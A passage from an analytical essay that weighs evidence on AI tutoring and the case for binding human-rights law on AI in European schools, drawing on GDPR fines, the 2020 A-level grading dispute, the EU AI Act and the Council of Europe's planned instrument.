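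Results for older students are also encouraging. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD in assessments designed to prevent AI use, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 undergraduates access to AI while they studied a new topic for up to 35 minutes. Those students scored 0.28 SD higher immediately and 0.21 SD higher a week later, without AI. The gains faded for students who had AI write their essays. These trials are better evidence about adults than about the children Holmes is concerned with.

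Oreopoulos and Low also cite evidence of harm. In a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later examinations taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided the harm. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), an independent evaluation of a science tutor called Medly, still describes the evidence from ordinary school science lessons as "comparatively sparse".

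Holmes's sentence is now too strong if it means that no independent researcher has found any benefit in a sizeable school trial. The Tennessee study found one, although the 2025 paper doesn't define "at scale" and Holmes might not accept that 18 schools in one district qualify. His wider standard also includes safety and children's development, and higher test scores don't establish either. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of premise 1, that some AI tutoring probably helps some pupils to learn but its longer-term effects on children remain largely unknown.

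### Where teachers are missing

The right to education may sometimes support using AI. A child with no mathematics teacher has a right to learn mathematics, and an effective AI tutor could help to fulfil it. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools in which a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, used twice a week, raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations.

Holmes accepts that AI may help some children for a while, until the computers stop working properly and end up on a shelf. But he argues that it does not solve the shortage of teachers and diverts money from training and employing them, though he gives no figures for this. The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per pupil per year, or $450 for a class of 30, which would not pay for a teacher. But the school already had computers and staff to supervise the sessions, so this figure is a poor guide to the cost in a village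 with neither.

Holmes and colleagues suggested in 2022 that AI might do more good by supporting inexperienced teachers. A 2025 trial by Wang and colleagues, also cited by Oreopoulos and Low, provides some support for this. Human tutors who received suggestions from AI raised the share of pupils mastering a topic by four percentage points, and the least experienced tutors improved most. Holmes is right that a government shouldn't treat software as a replacement for teachers, but his reply doesn't justify withholding a useful tool from children who are waiting for one.

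### Whether rights can settle disputes

Rights can also conflict. Parents have a right to choose their child's education, but Holmes and colleagues note that a parent who agrees to a tool that collects a lot of data may in effect waive the child's privacy. To take part in class, a child with a disability may need software that records her voice, so her access to education depends on giving up some privacy.

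The philosopher Cansu Canca argues in *AI & Global Governance* (2019) that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights can't resolve conflicts between rights. Canca's example is medical AI that could save lives but needs patients' private data. The Declaration protects both life and privacy but provides no way to choose between them, so people must turn to moral philosophy.

In *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019) take a more favourable view of human rights law. Courts already settle such conflicts by asking whether a restriction on a right is lawful and necessary, and their rulings can guide new cases. For the child with a disability, a court could ask whether the software needs to keep the recordings or could delete them after each lesson. Judges must still make a partly ethical judgement about how much loss of privacy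 a benefit justifies, but they have to give reasons for it, and the school has to comply with the ruling.

In *Beyond a Human Rights-based approach to AI Governance*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha considers the broader criticisms that human rights are too Western, individualistic, narrow and abstract to guide AI. Smuha argues that these criticisms do not justify abandoning rights. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper, abstractness is an advantage because it lets courts apply rights to new technology, though different courts may interpret them differently. Smuha also warns that rights give AI governance a direction but do not supply the mechanisms to carry it out. For example, a school could not follow Holmes's dignity rule without a list of the tasks that machines may do.

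Mathias Risse of Harvard University considers human rights indispensable but adds that they are no "escape hatch" from philosophy, because people disagree about what dignity, autonomy and meaningful consent are. The research institute Chatham House likewise holds that neither ethics nor human rights can replace the other. Holmes can accept this, because he and Zhgenti describe human rights as a pragmatic grounding for ethical principles and don't claim that rights are "always uncontroversial".

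Yeung and her co-authors nevertheless think that a system centred on human rights could end ethics washing. They call AI ethics an "empty vessel" for companies to fill, and prefer human rights partly because institutions already exist to investigate violations. They concede that rights cover many, but not all, of the concerns people raise about ethics. They would also require companies by law to test their systems against human rights, under an independent regulator able to investigate and punish them. Much of the proposal's strength comes from that regulator, because a company can praise children's rights as easily as it can publish a code of ethics, and parents would be no better protected if no one checked its claims.

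## From rights to binding law

European data protection authorities can already investigate and fine schools. In their 2022 report for the Council of Europe, Holmes and colleagues describe two cases in which an authority fined a school even though the school had obtained consent for a new technology.

### Why consent was not enough

An upper secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tested facial recognition to take attendance. Cameras filmed 22 students for about three weeks, with their consent. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality, which ran the school, 200,000 kronor (about €20,000).

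The GDPR gives special protection to face scans that identify people. The authority decided that the students had not consented freely, because they depended on the school. It also found the filming disproportionate to its purpose, since a teacher can call the register instead. The school could truthfully have confirmed on an ethics checklist that the students had agreed. A better checklist would also cover whether they could refuse and whether the school needed the data, but the school would still be assessing itself.

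The Polish case is less clear. A primary school in Gdańsk scanned the fingerprints of hundreds of children to check that they had paid for lunch. Their parents had consented in writing, but children who did not use the scanner had to wait at the back of the queue. In 2020 the Polish authority fined the school 20,000 złoty, partly because it could have checked payments with a card or a name. A Warsaw administrative court overturned the fine later that year, so the case does not establish that parents' consent is worthless.

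The Swedish decision supports premise 3, because a right backed by law stopped something that a promise might have allowed. But it weakens premise 4, because the authority relied on general data protection law and needed no special law for schools. The municipality paid the fine, not the company that supplied the technology.

### The exam results of 2020

When the pandemic closed exam halls in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a formula to set grades for A-levels, the exams pupils take at 18. The formula combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results. The policy brief on the study by Havinga and colleagues calls a grading system used during the pandemic "AI-based", but Ofqual's was an ordinary statistical model. The model lowered about 39 per cent of the grades teachers had proposed. Pupils protested, and four days after the results came out, the government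 gave them their teachers' grades where these were higher.

Lawyers had started to challenge the grades, but no court had ruled on them. The GDPR restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone, but Ofqual denied that its grades were such decisions, so the legal outcome was uncertain.

The law played a larger part in the dispute over the International Baccalaureate, a school diploma taken in many countries. In August 2020 the Norwegian data protection authority announced that it intended to order the organisation to correct its grades, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and fairly processed. The organisation revised many grades later that month, but pupils and schools had been protesting since July, so it is hard to say whether the regulator or the protests had more influence.

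Public pressure worked quickly for A-levels because hundreds of thousands of pupils received their results on the same morning. A girl whose tutoring software keeps her on easier exercises needs a legal remedy more than those pupils did, because she has no large group to protest with her and may not know that anything has gone wrong.

### The case for a law on AI in education

In a 2022 report for the Council of Europe, Holmes and colleagues concluded that there was a pressing need for both ethical guidance and regulation. They followed Leslie and colleagues, who had found no international law specifically about AI and thought existing law protected people only in part. Holmes and colleagues also pointed out that pupils' data often crosses borders, which makes it harder to know whose law applies. The Council of Europe held its first working conference on AI and education in October 2022,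 under the same title as the report.

Education ministers welcomed the idea of a legal instrument in September 2023. Havinga and colleagues then set out the case for it in seven steps. Several of the gaps they describe arise before or after a school buys a product. Companies have claimed that their software can detect autism with 96 per cent accuracy, or predict which pupils will harm themselves, and nobody audits these systems as educational tools. Developers usually train AI on adults' data, which may not suit children. A product may meet the rules when a school installs it but change with later updates, and the school has no duty to keep checking it.

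The three researchers also cite survey evidence that few Council of Europe member states had AI policies that addressed education separately, and UNESCO's finding that fewer than 10 per cent of schools and universities had formal policies or guidance on AI. The surveys show that schools lacked direction, but guidance could provide much of that direction without a treaty.

The policy brief on the work of Havinga and colleagues compares three options. Voluntary guidelines and self-regulation are quick and flexible, but nobody can enforce them. National laws can fit each country's schools, but they leave protection uneven and let companies take advantage of the weakest rules. A binding international instrument would give pupils similar protection across Europe, though governments would need time to agree on it and some might resist. The brief argues for the third option because software companies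 sell across borders and national governments cannot control that trade alone. It does not consider spending more on enforcing existing laws.

Under the preferred option, companies and schools would have to disclose how an AI system works and what data it uses. Independent auditors would check the system, schools would follow common standards when buying it, and someone would be clearly responsible if it harmed a pupil. Teachers, pupils and companies would help with oversight.

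The contents page of an earlier draft, the Council of Europe's *Preparatory study for the development of a legal instrument* (2024), lists five areas that a law might cover: checks on pupils' rights before a product enters the classroom, inappropriate material, products built on other products, mass manipulation of pupils or teaching, and clarity about how developers train a system and what they intend it to do. An example of a product built on another is a homework app that passes a pupil's question to a second company's language model, which the pupil may never have heard of. If the answer is dangerous, each company can blame the other unless the law assigns responsibility.

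Havinga and colleagues also suggest that a company with a licence in one country could sell its product in all the others. This would save companies money, but governments would have to trust each other's licences and find someone to do the testing. The Council of Europe's *Abridged report of the 7th plenary meeting* (2025) describes a related plan for a European framework with common standards for evaluating educational technology. Such a framework might provide the tests, but a government would still need a law to stop schools from using products that failed.

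The study served as background for a second working conference, held in Strasbourg in October 2024. About 130 people attended, according to the Council of Europe's conference report. They included experts nominated by governments, representatives of international organisations and professional associations, and specialists in children's rights. Any agreement they reached is evidence of support among informed people, but it did not commit any government. The conference aimed partly to develop recommendations for regulating AI in education, so people who thought regulation unnecessary had less reason to attend.

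Opinion at another of the organisation's conferences was more cautious. The Council of Europe's *Key takeaways conference ensuring quality education in the AI era* reports wide acceptance of an approach based on human rights. But the debate also included the view that, for now, better implementation of the Framework Convention, the AI Act and the GDPR would help with many of the risks. This view directly challenges premise 4.

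### What existing law covers

Among current laws, data protection law does the most to protect learners' rights. Holmes and colleagues wrote in the 2022 report for the Council of Europe that the GDPR, together with national education laws, gives learners some of the strongest data protection in the world. Norway's data protection authority has published a list of uses that schools must always assess for risks first, including cameras and software that systematically tracks pupils' skills, mental health or development.

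The EU's AI Act also covers more of education than the "narrow aspects" that Havinga and colleagues mention. Its ban on emotion detection applies in education except for medical or safety reasons, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*. The Act also classes as high-risk any AI meant to decide admissions, evaluate what pupils have learned, judge what level of education they should receive or detect cheating in tests. The systems that evaluate learning include those that use the results to steer a pupil's learning, as many adaptive tutors do.

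Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply high-risk systems must manage the risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible. Schools must monitor these systems in use, which fills part of the gap that the 2024 study describes. Most of these duties were originally due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses in education, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The teachers' union body ETUCE called the package a "rollback" that endangered the rights of children and teachers.

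Holmes's 2025 paper refers to article 69 of the AI Act, which covered voluntary codes of conduct in the Commission's 2021 draft. Those codes are now in article 95, and article 69 of the final Act gives member states access to a pool of experts. Neither version of article 69 gives pupils an enforceable right.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is broader and less detailed. States that join must protect human rights when AI is used, provide remedies and take account of children's particular needs. The convention applies directly to public authorities, such as state schools, but lets each state choose how to deal with the risks from private companies. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needed five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU has signed it, and in early 2026 the European Parliament was considering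 whether the EU should join. A government that has signed but not ratified the treaty is not yet bound by it.

These laws address many of the gaps described in premise 4, at least on paper and inside the EU. But none requires a company to show that its product teaches well. An AI mathematics tutor could keep data secure, treat boys and girls alike and let the teacher overrule it, and still teach fractions badly. Premise 4 is therefore more convincing about the quality of teaching than about privacy and bias.

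### A treaty or a recommendation

In March 2025 the Council of Europe's steering committee for education agreed to propose EDU-IA, the committee of experts now working on the instrument. The *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) give EDU-IA a mandate from January 2026 to the end of 2027. Each member has one vote. Other bodies, including the European Union and UNESCO, may send non-voting representatives. The plan allows for two two-day meetings a year, and the committee has four pieces of work to complete.

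A proposal for a draft legal instrument that would apply the Framework Convention to education is due by 31 December 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged report of the 9th plenary meeting* (2026), the steering committee approved a revised plan in March, with the committee's final outputs expected in November 2027. So even on the official timetable, pupils are unlikely to benefit from the instrument before 2028.

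Holmes led the earlier expert group and co-wrote the study, but others now hold the main roles. EDU-IA elected Daniela Hau of Luxembourg as chair and Vassilis Koutsoumpas of Greece as vice-chair at its first meeting, the Council of Europe reported. Mark Leiser, a legal scholar, is the principal drafter and will write the draft instrument and its explanatory documents, according to the Riga Graduate School of Law's *RGSL experts contribute to Council of Europe work on regulating AI*. Holmes's name appears in neither announcement.

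Nobody has yet announced whether the text will be a treaty or a recommendation, and the Riga school says that its final form depends on the governments. The Council of Europe has chosen different forms for two other projects. For the recognition of university qualifications, a working group recommended a binding convention, and by March 2026 the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, had decided that drafting should begin. For teaching people about AI, the Council of Europe chose a recommendation. Eunews (2026) reports that this recommendation implements article 20 of the Framework Convention, so the organisation has already used a non-binding text to apply part of that treaty to education and could easily do so again.

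Education ministers met in Podgorica, Montenegro, on 3 and 4 December 2026 to set their priorities for 2027 to 2030. They adopted a resolution that, according to ETUCE (2026), covers three topics: educators as builders of democratic culture, the future of teaching in the digital age, and academic freedom. The second may well affect how schools use AI, but a law on AI in education was not a separate topic.

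Holmes argues for binding law. A recommendation would not be binding, but it would still be more useful than a company's code. The Committee of Ministers can ask governments what they have done about a recommendation, judges may refer to it, and a parliament can turn it into national law. If a parliament did nothing, though, pupils in that country would have no new right to rely on.

### Would a binding instrument work?

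A treaty would not guarantee enforcement either. Holmes concedes that the UNCRC is weakly enforced. A United Nations committee reviews how governments treat children, and can hear complaints from children in some countries, but it cannot compel a government to act. The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments, but it hears cases against states, not companies. It usually hears them only after the national courts have finished, so a 12-year-old who complained about a tutoring program could be an adult before the court ruled.

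Holmes can reply that this is why children need more specific law, with a national regulator and a procedure that resolves complaints within a school year. The reply is reasonable, but a government could sign a treaty to look responsible and then give the regulator too little money to do its work.

The same point supports the view that general law would be enough if governments enforced it. The Swedish authority needed no new law to stop the facial recognition trial. If authorities lack the staff to apply the GDPR in schools, they will probably lack the staff to apply an education treaty too. But no general law requires a company to test whether its software helps children learn, so better enforcement would not make companies do this.

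New rules also take up schools' time. Holmes and colleagues acknowledged in the 2022 report for the Council of Europe that the existing data protection assessment is complex and needs considerable expertise. A small municipality may have nobody who can do it. Putting most of the work on suppliers would help, because they know how their products operate and could do it once for thousands of schools.

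Havinga and colleagues say there is little evidence that regulation holds back innovation, and point out that the pharmaceutical industry is both heavily regulated and innovative. The comparison is not very reassuring, because new drugs take years to reach patients. A successful drug can also earn enough to pay for its trials, but most reading apps could not. Software also changes far more often than drugs do. If every update needed a new trial, schoolchildren might be left with older, worse versions.

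The three researchers make a better point about the present arrangements. They cite an industry survey in which almost 65 per cent of European educational technology companies had considered leaving for other markets, and they blame differing national rules. A single set of rules could help these companies if governments did not simply add it to the existing ones. The rules would also need exceptions. Eye-tracking may be an intrusive way to profile most pupils, but a pupil who cannot use her hands may need it to take part in the lesson.

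Local control of schools is a more serious difficulty. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Recommendation on human capital in the European Union* (2026) repeats the long-standing rule that EU member states are responsible for what schools teach and how they organise education. In Germany the states run the schools, and in Switzerland the cantons do. An international instrument can set minimum standards for privacy, appeals and safety without changing the curriculum, as the GDPR already does for data. Binding rules about good teaching methods would be much harder to write. Holmes's case for a special law is strongest on teaching, because existing law covers it least, but governments are also least likely to give up control of it.

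A compromise would be to require evidence without prescribing a teaching method. A company that promised better reading would have to publish an independent test of whether children read better, and each education authority could then decide whether the method suited its schools. This would leave teachers free to disagree about phonics or homework while stopping companies from selling products on anecdotes alone.

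A European instrument would not bind governments elsewhere, although many of the largest AI companies are American. Canada, Japan, Mexico and the United States may send representatives to EDU-IA but cannot vote. European governments could still require any company that sells to their schools to follow the rules, wherever it is based. Pupils in Tennessee or Sierra Leone would benefit only if the company chose to sell the same version there.
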